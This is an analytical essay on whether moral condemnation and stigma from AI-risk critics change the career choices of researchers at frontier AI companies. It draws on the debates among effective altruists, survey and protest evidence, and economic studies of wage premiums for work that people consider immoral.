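# Whether moral pressure changes the career choices of technical researchers

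## How could moral pressure reach a researcher's career choice?

Moral pressure is any attempt to change what people do by telling them, or others, that it is wrong. Some critics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now direct it at the engineers and scientists who build the most capable AI models. They want the work to become shameful, so that people leave it and potential recruits choose something else. Whether this can succeed depends on how blame from outsiders affects people's decisions about their jobs. It would also be hard to tell whether it had succeeded.

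### The terms

One example of moral pressure in AI is the online appeal *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*. Condemnation is a narrower term that means publicly blaming a person or group for what they do. In late November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on the protest when he was on his tenth day. Callender targeted the company, and an employee walking past him might or might not take the protest personally.

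Occupational stigma is a lasting mark of disgrace that leads people to treat everyone in an occupation worse. A possible example in AI comes from a dating event in San Francisco in October 2026. 凤凰网's *美国年轻人恋爱新观* (2026), a Chinese article on American dating, reports that the audience booed when the host introduced the jobs of four single men on stage, two of whom worked in AI. The host had run the same event in seven American cities and had met that reaction only in San Francisco.

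Does an evening of booing amount to stigma? In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that the discredit depends on what other people expect. He observed that people without a college degree hide this in some American jobs, while in others the few who have a degree hide it. *Developing a Stigma Scale for the Workplace* applies the idea to the ordinary work of airline cabin crew.

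Bruce Link and Jo Phelan later gave what became the standard definition. Andersen, Varga and Folker (2022), in *On the definition of stigma*, count six conditions in it: people label a difference, attach a negative stereotype to it, separate "us" from "them", and impose a loss of status and discrimination; they have the power to make this matter; and the labelled people react emotionally. Andersen and colleagues would keep only the label, the stereotype, a common name that sets the group apart, and unequal power. Psychiatric patients may call their doctors "pill pushers", but the doctors carry no stigma because the patients cannot do much to their lives. A highly paid AI engineer does not fit this power condition well either. People who boo at a dating event can refuse a second date, but they have little say over the engineer's promotion or mortgage. Power can shift, however. Andersen and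 colleagues point out that smokers had no reason to worry about the label fifty years ago and have good reason now.

*We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* (artificial general intelligence and superintelligence) calls for stigma, but that call does not create it.

Persuasion means changing someone's choice by changing their beliefs, without a social penalty. Most real appeals combine persuasion with a social penalty, but *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is close to pure persuasion. The post answers the question of whether to work at a leading AI company with a flat "No", then argues against each of the usual reasons for joining. However, it also describes joining as "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", which a reader who already works at such a company may well take as blame.

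### The companies and the work

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in the summer of 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. Capabilities research makes models more able, for instance through larger training runs or better model designs. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and do no serious harm. The two overlap a good deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give answers more like those they prefer. Most of the field counts this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk on balance, while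 *Several promising software engineers have asked me* holds that most safety work inside the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". Moving to a safety team therefore satisfies some of a researcher's critics but gives others no reason to stop objecting.

### Five choices

Moral pressure could alter a career at several points, sometimes years apart. A student chooses a field, often long before any AI company knows of them. A graduate chooses an employer, and has more alternatives than a few years ago. 80,000 Hours mentions government institutes, nonprofit research organisations and academic groups. Inside a company, a researcher may have some say over which project to accept.

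Researchers also choose whether to stay at an organisation. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and staying to object "voice". Money is a strong reason to stay. Pay packages often reward people for remaining through at least the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of this.

The last choice is what to do after leaving. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021, according to PBS, and started another frontier AI company. Counting departures from OpenAI would therefore overstate how many people left the industry. People who leave also choose whether to speak out. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives before May 2024 to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

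### Four routes from pressure to choice

The most direct route is through social disapproval. Friends argue, a parent stops boasting, a date loses interest, or other scientists think less of the work. This can affect researchers who disagree with the criticism, as long as it bothers them. One San Francisco teacher told reporters that she counts a job at OpenAI against a date from the start because she dislikes companies that try to replace human workers, though she trusts Anthropic more because it talks about safety. The strength of the pressure depends on whose opinion the researcher cares about. 凤凰网 also cites the founder of a matchmaking service for Chinese people in North America, some of whose clients now ask for AI engineers, ideally from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the hostility is directed at people who use AI rather than those who build it. *Even San Francisco Is Turning Against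 AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a dating profile that warns off anyone who uses AI, a group that includes a large part of the city.

Social disapproval is also fairly easy to avoid. Goffman separates the "discredited", whose stigma others already know about, from the "discreditable", who can still hide it. An AI engineer at a party is usually in the second group and can simply claim to work in "software". The engineer can also spend time with people who approve, or accept the disapproval in return for higher pay (economists call the extra pay a moral wage premium).

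A changed moral belief is harder to escape, since the researcher still holds it when no critic is present. But believing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to make someone refuse a job. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and these were people working in the field. To refuse, a person must also believe that their own work adds to the danger and that the good they could do from inside doesn't outweigh it. They must also reject the replacement argument, which holds that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the job. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* addresses these further beliefs. For example, it replies to those who hope to raise the alarm from inside that companies will reserve the key information for senior staff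 and that a whistleblower usually gets one chance.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that new employees may come to take the risks less seriously simply from being around their colleagues. If they are right, persuasion probably works best before someone joins.

Pressure can also threaten a researcher's self-conception, their sense of who they are and what they are doing in their work. Goffman thought that stigmatised people usually share the standards of those who look down on them, which makes shame possible. *The Power in Rural Place Stigma* describes the internalised form of stigma as researchers on mental illness understand it: people accept the stereotype, expect rejection, and believe the stereotype fits them. A scientist who thinks her work protects the public, but half believes a stranger who tells her she endangers it, has a conflict that a raise won't resolve. She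 might resign, change teams, move to a company with a better reputation for caution (Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible one), or decide that her critics don't understand the work. Goffman allowed for this last response, noting that some people remain "protected by identity beliefs" and feel no shame. Appeals to quit sometimes offer a new self-conception to replace the old one. In the thread under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person giving advice predicts that the public will soon see those who leave as early heroes.

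The last way moral pressure could reach a researcher is by showing her that others will refuse too. Suppose she would turn down capabilities work if a fifth of her colleagues did the same, but otherwise sees no point. She needs to know how many people think as she does, rather than hear a new argument or harsher criticism, and that is difficult to find out when people keep quiet. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, on whether to take roles that advance capabilities, consists of 11 responses from people who did not want to be named.

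An open letter can show a researcher that colleagues share her worry about AI development. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signers at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. A signer therefore learned that many colleagues shared her worry, but much less about how many would give anything up for it. Signing a letter that one's employer endorses requires little sacrifice, and the signers had asked for a government capability without offering to stop work.

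### What would count as evidence

In an invented example, Ines finishes a doctorate in machine learning with two offers. A frontier AI company will pay her $500,000 a year to help train larger models, and a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour will pay $170,000. She picks the nonprofit. Her brother had called the company's work shameful, and she had read an essay about the risks that she found convincing. But the company had also just laid off a neighbouring team, a new visa rule had put her start date there in doubt, and her partner lives in the nonprofit's city. When a reporter asks why she turned the company down, she sincerely talks about the risks.

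Condemnation changed Ines's choice only if she would have joined the company had her brother and people like him kept quiet. We can't settle that by asking her, even if she answers sincerely, because the visa rule alone might have kept her away. If the essay changed her mind, she was moved by persuasion, not condemnation. It is just as easy to miss a real effect. Suppose Ines joins the company but, with her brother's words in mind, insists on working on a safety team. A count of new hires would show no effect, though he changed what she works on.

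Changes in the number of applications a company receives are also hard to attribute to moral pressure. Applications may fall because rivals pay more, because layoffs frighten people, or because a law restricts whom the company can hire. They may also rise even though condemnation deters many people, if salaries are rising fast enough to offset this. Better evidence would come from comparing similar people who faced different amounts of blame while pay, job security and law stayed the same. Employers' records of declined offers would help, as would experiments in which some candidates read criticism of a job and others see the same job without it.

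Good experiments could also separate the routes. If people are responding to social consequences, they should accept the job more readily when nobody they know will find out. If their beliefs have changed, secrecy should make no difference. If they treat other people's refusals as a signal, their choices should shift when they learn how many have refused, even without hearing a new argument. The effect of a threatened self-conception is harder to isolate, but it should appear in how people, including those who stay, describe their work before and after criticism.

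Public resignations, such as those from AI companies between 2024 and 2026, get the most attention as evidence, but they are a selected sample. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. People who leave for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, rarely get such attention. Some moral reasons also go unreported, since leavers who depend on a reference or have signed an agreement not to criticise may keep them private. Even the reasons for a public exit can be unclear. Tech Brew (2026) reported that two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within two days in February 2026 with friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew read that month's departures as a sign of an ethical problem, but granted that turnover at big technology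 firms is normal. A cluster of exits is hard to interpret without the usual rate of leaving for comparison.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people tend to say they will do more than they actually do. It is easy to say in a survey that one would refuse a job at OpenAI, but refusing a real offer can mean giving up a great deal. The July letter had more than 1,300 signatures by the time Fortune mentioned it alongside Coxon's single resignation. Those two numbers don't measure the gap between intention and action, because signing the letter was not a promise to quit.

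The effect of moral pressure is hardest to detect in people who never applied. If a student hears at nineteen that AI work is disgraceful and chooses structural engineering instead, no AI company will have a record of her. Surveys of students might reveal such choices, as might comparing enrolment in AI with enrolment in neighbouring subjects, though enrolment also depends on pay and the job market.

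## Who wants AI research to be stigmatised, and how much stigma is there now?

Many of the calls to stigmatise AI research come from people who know the researchers personally. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, came to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some now campaign against the AI companies and others work for them. The two groups often still share friends, and sometimes houses, so their arguments about stigma have partly been about how to treat people they like.

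### The debate in 2022

In an August 2022 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out how odd it was that AI safety advocates and capabilities researchers were on such friendly terms. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community", in which Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He then set out the case for more hostility within the law. People might press for regulation, or "glare a little" at a friend who goes into capabilities research instead of admiring the project.

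Alexander also gave reasons to dislike the idea, which Grace (2022) summarised and disputed in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Criticism might mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones build advanced AI first. It might also damage the friendships that get safety researchers a hearing inside the companies. Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be careful is no betrayal. Grace added that even if it would be a betrayal coming from their friends, many other people have a stake in the outcome and owe the researchers no such loyalty.

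Grace's list of ways to slow AI included publicly rebuking people who disagree and campaigning to stigmatise risky actions. She expected broad condemnation to "trickle into myriad decisions", including which jobs people take, without a central body having to organise it. As an example, she observed that many people find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would now be weird.

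AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* offers another explanation for the friendliness that puzzled Alexander. Safety and capabilities researchers both hope for a technological utopia and think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe. The essay compares safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and fewer pipeline spills. It would not be surprising if one of those environmentalists later founded a fracking company. If this is right, the people who have thought longest about the danger are badly placed to shame anyone for working on AI, and strong condemnation is more likely to come from outsiders.

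### Miller's forecast of a backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expected stigma against AI research to come from the general public. He argued this in a May 2023 essay for a contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. He thought most forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing. Miller argued that an angry public could cut off both. He took no position in the essay on whether this would be good.

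He argued that two centuries of stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, had prepared the public for a backlash that needed only a trigger. The first trigger he listed was unemployment. Language models were improving faster than robots, so he expected lawyers, accountants and programmers to lose their jobs before manual workers did. Such people are educated and politically active, and without work they would have time to organise. He thought this would take 5 to 20 years. Sex could also set off a backlash, for instance through chatbots that imitate a neighbour or a former partner. So could violence, once criminals and terrorists used hacked cars or drones and the public noticed what the attacks had in common. People could react to any of these triggers without accepting, or even having heard, the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

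Miller then described what would happen once people saw AI as evil. Moral disgust spreads to anything associated with its target, so people would find researchers repulsive as friends and refuse to date them. Parents would disown them and landlords would turn them away. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and the shares of a large company that owned an AI laboratory would fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. Chip makers, cloud providers, banks, law firms and even caterers would stop serving the industry.

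Once AI research was stigmatised, legal bans would follow. Miller pointed out that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War, and human cloning once it became stigmatised in the 1990s, because the public already found them repugnant, while bans on cannabis broke down as the stigma faded. Ordinary people would also report violations of an AI research ban, which would make enforcement cheaper.

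The legal step has the best historical support, though the revulsion at mustard gas came after armies had used it on soldiers. The step about suppliers looks weak. A chip maker could do an AI company serious harm by refusing to supply it, but would lose some of its best customers. A caterer's refusal would have very little effect. Investors had shown no sign of turning away from AI companies by late 2026.

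### Are AI researchers unusually easy to shame?

Miller supported the claim about talent by comparing AI researchers with scientists who study intelligence, sex differences or behaviour genetics. Those scientists have faced hostility for decades, and he wrote that the ones who remain tend to be disagreeable and brave, and have learned to cope. AI researchers are used to high status and admiration, so he thought blame would shock them. They could move to cybersecurity, gaming or cryptocurrency, where the work is also interesting and well paid.

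People with no experience of blame plausibly find it harder to bear. But the fields in Miller's comparison still exist, which suggests that stigma can shrink a field without emptying it. Grace thinks stigma has clearly slowed research on intelligence. AI researchers could also toughen in the same way, especially if disapproval builds up slowly and the most sensitive people leave first. Those who mostly want the respect of other researchers also lose little when strangers stop admiring them.

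The claim that they could easily move has held up less well. In 2025 Miller complained that AI companies were paying staff hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, enough to make them ignore their ethical qualms. If so, leaving is expensive, whereas his forecast assumed it would be fairly cheap. Commenters had the same disagreement under *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, which urges people to quit. Its author said that staff could find comparable salaries elsewhere. A critic answered that most of them would expect to earn less once the growth in their shares' value was counted, and noted that she had admitted in the post that the money is hard to give up. An engineer at a frontier AI company probably has other good offers, but she may still lose a lot of money by accepting one.

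### From forecast to plea

By 2025 Miller was no longer neutral. In an online discussion about how openly to warn of AI risk, he argued that technical warnings sound insincere unless the people giving them also condemn those responsible. He compared this to a parent, who wouldn't stop at analysing the incentives of someone she believed was threatening her children. Miller wanted critics to call the people who lead, staff, fund or defend the AGI industry evil, including the companies' safety teams, and to ostracise them. He thought that after some months of shame and isolation, critics should offer these people a path to redemption through exposing what they had seen inside the industry and joining the fight against superintelligence.

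The plan depends on that last part, because someone who will stay condemned whatever she does has little reason to leave. But the offer works only if other people honour it, and no campaigner can promise an engineer that her old friends will take her back. Miller also asked for much more than a resignation. Speaking publicly about a former employer can mean breaking a confidentiality agreement, so a researcher who was ready to leave quietly might not accept the conditions for forgiveness.

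Several people in the discussion agreed that the work was terrible but would not call the workers evil. One cited a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife, Berurya, tells him that the verse he relies on asks for sins to cease, not sinners. On this view, critics can call the work evil and still leave the person room to give it up. Someone else worried about false accusations, because an apology hardly repairs the damage after one has told decent people to shun someone. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* also warns that treating people as enemies does harm, though one person replied that enmity can be one-sided and that the side that fails to recognise it may fare worse. Miller granted that he was polarising the issue, but said that a decade of polite conversation between AI developers and safety experts had failed, and that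 critics should polarise it while they still had some moral leverage.

### Elmore on selling out

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told effective altruists at these companies to "Wake up and quit." She allowed that joining had once made some sense, and in 2016 she had thought it worth trying to place safety-minded people at OpenAI. But the companies grew, and ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. She no longer believed that one newcomer among a thousand employees could change anything, and expected the newcomer to change instead.

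Critics of the post told her that a person could do good from inside the company, for example by doing well-resourced safety research, alerting governments, or influencing colleagues or how the company deploys its models. Another commenter, who took no side on whether to work there, suggested precautions for employees: living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company, and committing publicly to conditions under which they would leave.

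When someone asked Elmore what would happen if all the effective altruists at the companies left at once, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies. She thought the benefit would come from what people could say afterwards. In her view, employees keep quiet about the danger because of confidentiality agreements or loyalty to friends, and some outsiders keep quiet because they hope for a job. If a company replaced each departing employee within a month, Miller's plan would therefore fail, but hers could still work.

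Elmore's best-known condemnation was of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom many effective altruists admired. In November 2025 he announced in a long essay that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought that companies like it were building something that might destroy humanity's future. Elmore called him a sellout. She discussed the episode with Shapira in mid-2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said she had not expected much of a reaction, but magazines wrote about it. She had also been angry that people congratulated Carlsmith on his decision. If joining a frontier AI company carried a strong stigma among people who fear extinction from AI, one would expect the congratulations, rather than the insult, to have caused the scandal.

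In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore uses a different kind of pressure, the threat of punishment. She imagines a disaster that turns the world against AI but leaves most people alive. Survivors then hold Nuremberg-style trials, and AI developers probably go to jail, even though they broke no law at the time. Elmore told Shapira that she wrote this to get people to leave now and had no particular policy in mind. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, doubted that retroactive punishment was a key part of any strategy and preferred to pass a law and punish people who break it afterwards. A researcher who resigned because she feared prison would be responding to a threat of force and might feel no shame about her work.

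### Who should bear the stigma?

Some supporters of stigma want a narrower target than Miller did. One argued that stigma should fall on people responsible for building AGI or superintelligence, not on everyone associated with it. This would spare developers of self-driving cars and people who work on stopping AI. Miller largely agreed. Another participant would blame only the chief executives, and cited the suffragette Lady Constance Lytton, who described policemen and even prison guards as very good people and criticised only their leaders. Blaming only executives would be kinder to ordinary researchers but would put much less pressure on their careers.

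Critics disagree most about safety researchers who work at AI companies. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting models also help companies turn them into products, and that a visible commitment to safety helps companies recruit idealistic staff. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that because nobody knows which strategy will make AGI safe, people may criticise a company's strategy but shouldn't judge or ostracise the individuals who work there. One reader replied that career choices matter a lot and that the community thrives on having norms.

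In *Agrippa's shortform*, Agrippa is bothered that people who hear that someone does capabilities research respond as most of society responds to any job: "oh you work in gain of function? that sounds neat". (Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new, sometimes dangerous, abilities to study them.) Agrippa acknowledges that it might be worth tolerating five capabilities researchers to gain one safety researcher, but would still like less of this casual acceptance.

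Critics object to 80,000 Hours advertising jobs at AI companies because, they say, a listing signals effective altruism's moral approval of the employer. Limiting the listings to safety jobs wouldn't satisfy them, because they expect people in those jobs to fail to influence management, while the listings undermine any attempt to stigmatise the company. Another critic objects that 80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic after the company had turned from cautious internal research towards products for Amazon and the military. The argument for the listings is much the same as the one Elmore's critics made for working inside AI companies. The dispute is partly about whether a few good hires are worth the loss of a clear moral message, and people who think the hires achieve nothing will say they aren't. A graduate who trusts 80,000 Hours will probably give more weight to its listing than to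 a stranger's post calling the job evil.

Researchers could also withhold their effort without resigning. Grace suggested helping researchers coordinate to stop doing work they think might kill everyone. This would suit people who would refuse if enough colleagues did the same. Individual appeals to quit are least convincing to this group.

### How many people would have to agree?

The main objection to all these plans is that, unless nearly everyone disapproves of AI research, researchers can spend their time with people who don't. An AI engineer in San Francisco has colleagues who admire her work, and may well live with one of them. One reader's counterexample to Miller was the pornography industry, which has a mild stigma but is enormous and has no trouble attracting talented people, because there is money in it.

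Miller's first response was that the pornography business is very decentralised. He had also argued that small groups working in secret wouldn't get far with AI, since progress needs large institutions. This is a reasonable answer for funding and suppliers, because a frontier AI company can't hide what it does from its bank. It works less well for staff, because a large, lawful employer protects its workers from disapproval better than a decentralised trade does.

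One of Elmore's critics thought the consensus she needed was practically impossible unless something big changed first. That change might be scientists coming to agree and leading the public, or people becoming frightened by AI's effects on everyday life. Elmore replied that countries had agreed on nonproliferation treaties before. Her critic thought a pause on AI would be harder than any of those because AI is worth so much money.

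Moral disapproval may also work better once most people share it. One of Miller's readers pointed out that disapproval does seem to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are vegetarian. Where vegetarians are a tiny minority, calling meat-eaters evil makes bystanders decide which side is unreasonable, and they may well decide it is the vegetarians. Miller answered that most people are already worried about AI but don't know that they are in the majority. If so, publicising the polls might do more than another denunciation.

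Grace's essay, written before this exchange, contains a better reply. She argues that a norm can survive even if few people believe in the reasons for it, and gives political correctness as an example. A committed core punishes violations, and others join in because they fear punishment for staying silent. Stigma against AI work could spread the same way from a fairly small group.

That seems right but incomplete. It means stigma doesn't have to be universal, but the group has to include people whose opinion the researcher cares about, such as her friends, her old professors, or the colleagues she hopes to work with next. Carlsmith's reception suggests that in 2025 even effective altruists were not enforcing such a norm. The problem is greater for researchers who can work abroad. International surveys collected in Stanford University's AI Index have found that people in China are much more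 positive about AI than Americans are.

### How much stigma is there in late 2026?

Pew Research Center surveys have repeatedly found that more Americans are concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In another American survey, 55 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12 percent disagreed. Elmore, who is an advocate, told Shapira that 60 to 80 percent of the public support her organisation's positions, depending on the question. However, people can support a pause without thinking badly of AI researchers.

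All of these questions are about AI or what governments should do. Nobody seems to have directly measured what people think of those who build AI. A father may worry that AI will take his job and still be proud of a daughter at OpenAI. People can also use a product every day and look down on those who make it, as the pornography example shows. It would be better to ask respondents whether they would be happy to see a relative marry an AI researcher, or would rent a flat to one. Sociologists have asked similar questions about ethnic groups since the 1920s. The answers would be most informative if the survey also covered lawyers, oil engineers and ordinary programmers, since a dislike of highly paid newcomers could easily be mistaken for a dislike of AI work.

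Without such a survey, we have to rely on behaviour. The audience at the San Francisco dating event booed individuals because of their jobs, which is closer to stigma than anything in the polls. But this was one evening in one city, and Miller predicted far worse treatment of AI researchers, with divorces, disowned children and landlords who refuse to rent to them.

Protests have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a demonstration in San Francisco where the crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages, even though protests are popular there and hostility to AI companies is growing. Hunger strikers such as Elliot Callender, outside Anthropic in November, make a much greater sacrifice, but there are very few of them. Low attendance is weak evidence about opinion, because far more people might share the protesters' view than would protest in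 the street. It is better evidence about pressure, because protests put little pressure on employees who never meet a protester.

Elmore, the best-known organiser of such protests, has also changed her approach. She told Shapira that she had expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting directly against the industry. The group now concentrates on helping voters talk to their elected representatives, so she has moved from San Francisco to Washington. She described an "exodus" of others doing the same. If these campaigners succeed, the law may require researchers to stop some of their work, even if they feel no shame about it.

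Religious disapproval could reach people who never read an online forum. Miller imagined priests, pastors and rabbis shunning AI researchers for their work. The Vatican published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, which brings the subject to Catholics everywhere, including those who work at AI companies. But papal teaching about a technology doesn't necessarily lead parishes to shun its engineers. The stigma a Catholic researcher faced would depend on how her own priest and fellow parishioners interpreted the text.

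## How much more must people be paid to do work they think wrong?

If AI work became shameful, AI companies could respond by paying more for it. The idea of such a moral wage premium goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned so much partly because of "the discredit of employing them in this manner". He expected their pay to fall if the public ever stopped looking down on the stage, since more people would then want to perform. Smith's other explanation, that such talent is rare, has held up better, since film stars are still highly paid long after acting stopped being disreputable.

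Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turned the idea into a small model. Someone accepts a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, and u is what the person could get elsewhere. I measures how immoral people consider the job, and θ (theta) measures how much this particular person minds doing immoral things. When I goes up, fewer people will do the job at any given wage, so the wage has to rise. The job then goes to people with a low θ, which economists call sorting.

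In this model, θ combines a person's own conscience with their worry about what others think. Critics of AI can affect these separately, so it is more useful here to split θ into a moral cost and a social cost, both in dollars. A researcher accepts a job when its pay advantage exceeds the sum of the two. Condemnation raises the social cost, while persuasion raises the moral cost.

### Ten researchers

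Suppose a frontier AI company wants to hire from a group of ten equally good researchers. Their moral costs are $0, $100,000, $200,000 and so on up to $900,000 a year, and the AI job pays $550,000 a year more than their best alternative. The six people with moral costs of $500,000 or less accept. Critics then make the job disreputable enough to impose a social cost of $100,000 a year on everyone who takes it. The researcher whose moral cost is $500,000 leaves, because her total cost is now $600,000, more than the extra pay. If the company raises pay by $100,000 a year, she comes back.

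A raise of slightly more than $50,000 would have been enough for her. But unless the company can make her a private offer, it has to give her five colleagues the same $100,000 raise, so it pays an extra $600,000 a year to keep one person. The critics have raised the company's costs without reducing its staff. The raise exactly compensates the colleagues for the disapproval, and any of them who doesn't care what strangers think is $100,000 a year richer than before the campaign began.

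The company loses exactly one researcher because the example spaces the moral costs evenly. If five of the ten had no qualms and the other five would refuse at any salary, neither the social cost nor the raise would change anyone's decision. If all ten had moral costs of about $500,000, the company would lose all its researchers to the same social cost. So the effect depends on how many people are close to refusing, and nobody knows that number for AI researchers.

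Raising someone's moral cost can have a much larger effect on that person. Suppose an essay convinces the researcher at $200,000 that her work could kill people, and her moral cost rises to $2 million. No ordinary raise would bring her back, so, leaving the social cost aside, the company would do better to hire the researcher at $600,000, who would come for a raise of slightly more than $50,000.

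A low premium is weak evidence that people don't mind the work, because the premium depends on how much the last person hired minds it. In the example, a company that needed only one of the ten could pay no premium, even though nine of them object. To hire all ten, it would have to pay more than $900,000 extra.

### Refusing when it costs money

In 1996 the economist Robert Frank studied this pay premium by asking students to choose between pairs of similar jobs at employers of different moral standing. This is better than comparing different occupations, such as cigarette salesman and nurse. But the jobs were hypothetical, and the students' answers would reflect both conscience and reputation.

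Frank begins *What price the moral high ground?* by pointing out that economists can explain any choice by assuming a taste for it. If a man drinks the used oil from his car and dies in agony, they can always say that he must have really liked the oil. Similarly, if a researcher turns down an extra $550,000, we can always say that her moral objection outweighed the money, whatever her real reason. A proper test therefore needs a measure of moral concern that doesn't come from the job choice.

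Schneider and colleagues built such a measure into two laboratory experiments in Zurich. In the first, 240 people played a game in which they could lie about a die roll to earn more, at the risk of reducing a donation for children's malaria treatment. The experimenters classed about 27 percent as less moral because they lied to earn more and never lied when it would lower their earnings. Everyone then spent 15 rounds in a small labour market, where six workers named the wage they wanted for advising a client. In some markets the job was to give honest advice. In others it took the same effort, but workers had to recommend the one option out of ten that would cost both the client and the malaria charity money.

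Almost everyone wanted the honest work. The less moral group asked for the dishonest work 91 percent of the time, and the more moral group only 62 percent. The wage for honest work settled near 2.90 Swiss francs a round, and dishonest work paid about 2.60 francs more, a premium of close to 90 percent. The premium grew over the rounds, even though those who refused could see what the others were earning. About a fifth of the more moral group never offered to do the dishonest work, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs, twenty times what the first unit of work cost them. Higher pay is therefore unlikely to persuade such people.

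The second experiment, with 354 people, is a good test of the replacement argument. The objectionable job was to send out a false statement playing down gun deaths among American minors, and to move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Computerised workers filled any vacancy, so refusing the job prevented none of the harm. Someone who took the job could pay a small amount to make the transfer smaller, which the computerised workers never did, so a person who cared only about consequences should have wanted the job.

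The more moral group still asked for the work less often than the others, 79 percent of the time against 97 percent. In the last five rounds, the work paid 59 percent more than the opposite job, which was to send a true statement and move money to the gun-safety charity. One participant chose to leave the room and give up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations. So people will sometimes refuse work even when they accept that someone else will do it. Their refusals achieved nothing in this experiment, as the replacement argument predicts.

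These experiments isolate a job's immorality from its other features, which no wage survey can do, but they don't separate stigma from personal belief. Participants saw photographs of the other workers in their market and a record of who had taken which jobs, so they risked some embarrassment. In a separate study, though, people from the same pool failed to recognise each other 99 percent of the time. I suspect this is why the authors describe the social pressure as weak, and it suggests that most of the premium came from conscience. Running the same markets without the photographs would show whether it did.

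### Wages in Switzerland and Sweden

The premiums in real labour markets are smaller. Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland how immoral they considered various industries and compared the answers with wages from 2010 to 2016. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 percent more, after adjusting for things like age, experience and managerial duties. The researchers had picked those industries themselves, so they also asked assistants who didn't know the hypothesis to choose 50. The premium was then 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using ratings from a sample broadly representative of the German- and French-speaking population. The wage samples had 32,638 and 47,935 observations.

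But we can't tell from a large sample alone why the industries pay more. Moneylending, for example, ranks as fairly immoral, but it may pay well because it is profitable or hires unusually able people.

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) account better for ability in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*. They used records covering the Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 and concentrated on men, because the army had tested the cognitive and social skills of most of them at enlistment. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability. Men in the fifth of sectors rated most sustainable earned about 8 percent less than similar men in the same occupation in other sectors. The gap was about 5 percent among those who had worked in both kinds of sector and nearly 10 percent among those who had stayed in one kind. We'd expect this difference if people with the strongest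 feelings about sustainability choose one kind of sector early and stay in it. Shorter hours and better career prospects did not explain the gap.

People's beliefs about a sector seemed to matter more than its emissions. In low-emission sectors that the raters did not consider especially green, the pay gap was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could be because workers share the public's beliefs or because they just want the public's approval.

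The Swedish result also concerns how much less people will accept for admirable work, which may differ from how much more they demand for work they think wrong. In the gun experiment, people gave up money to avoid doing harm but not to do good. The job that helped the gun-safety charity paid about the same as a neutral one.

One part of the Swedish study comes closer to measuring the effect of condemnation. Krueger and colleagues compared a firm's pay in years when bad news about its environmental, social or governance record increased with its pay in other years. Earnings were 1.5 percent higher in the bad years, or 1.9 percent higher when they followed individual workers. Condemnation might explain only part of even this small difference, because a firm in trouble may pay bonuses for extra work or to stop people leaving.

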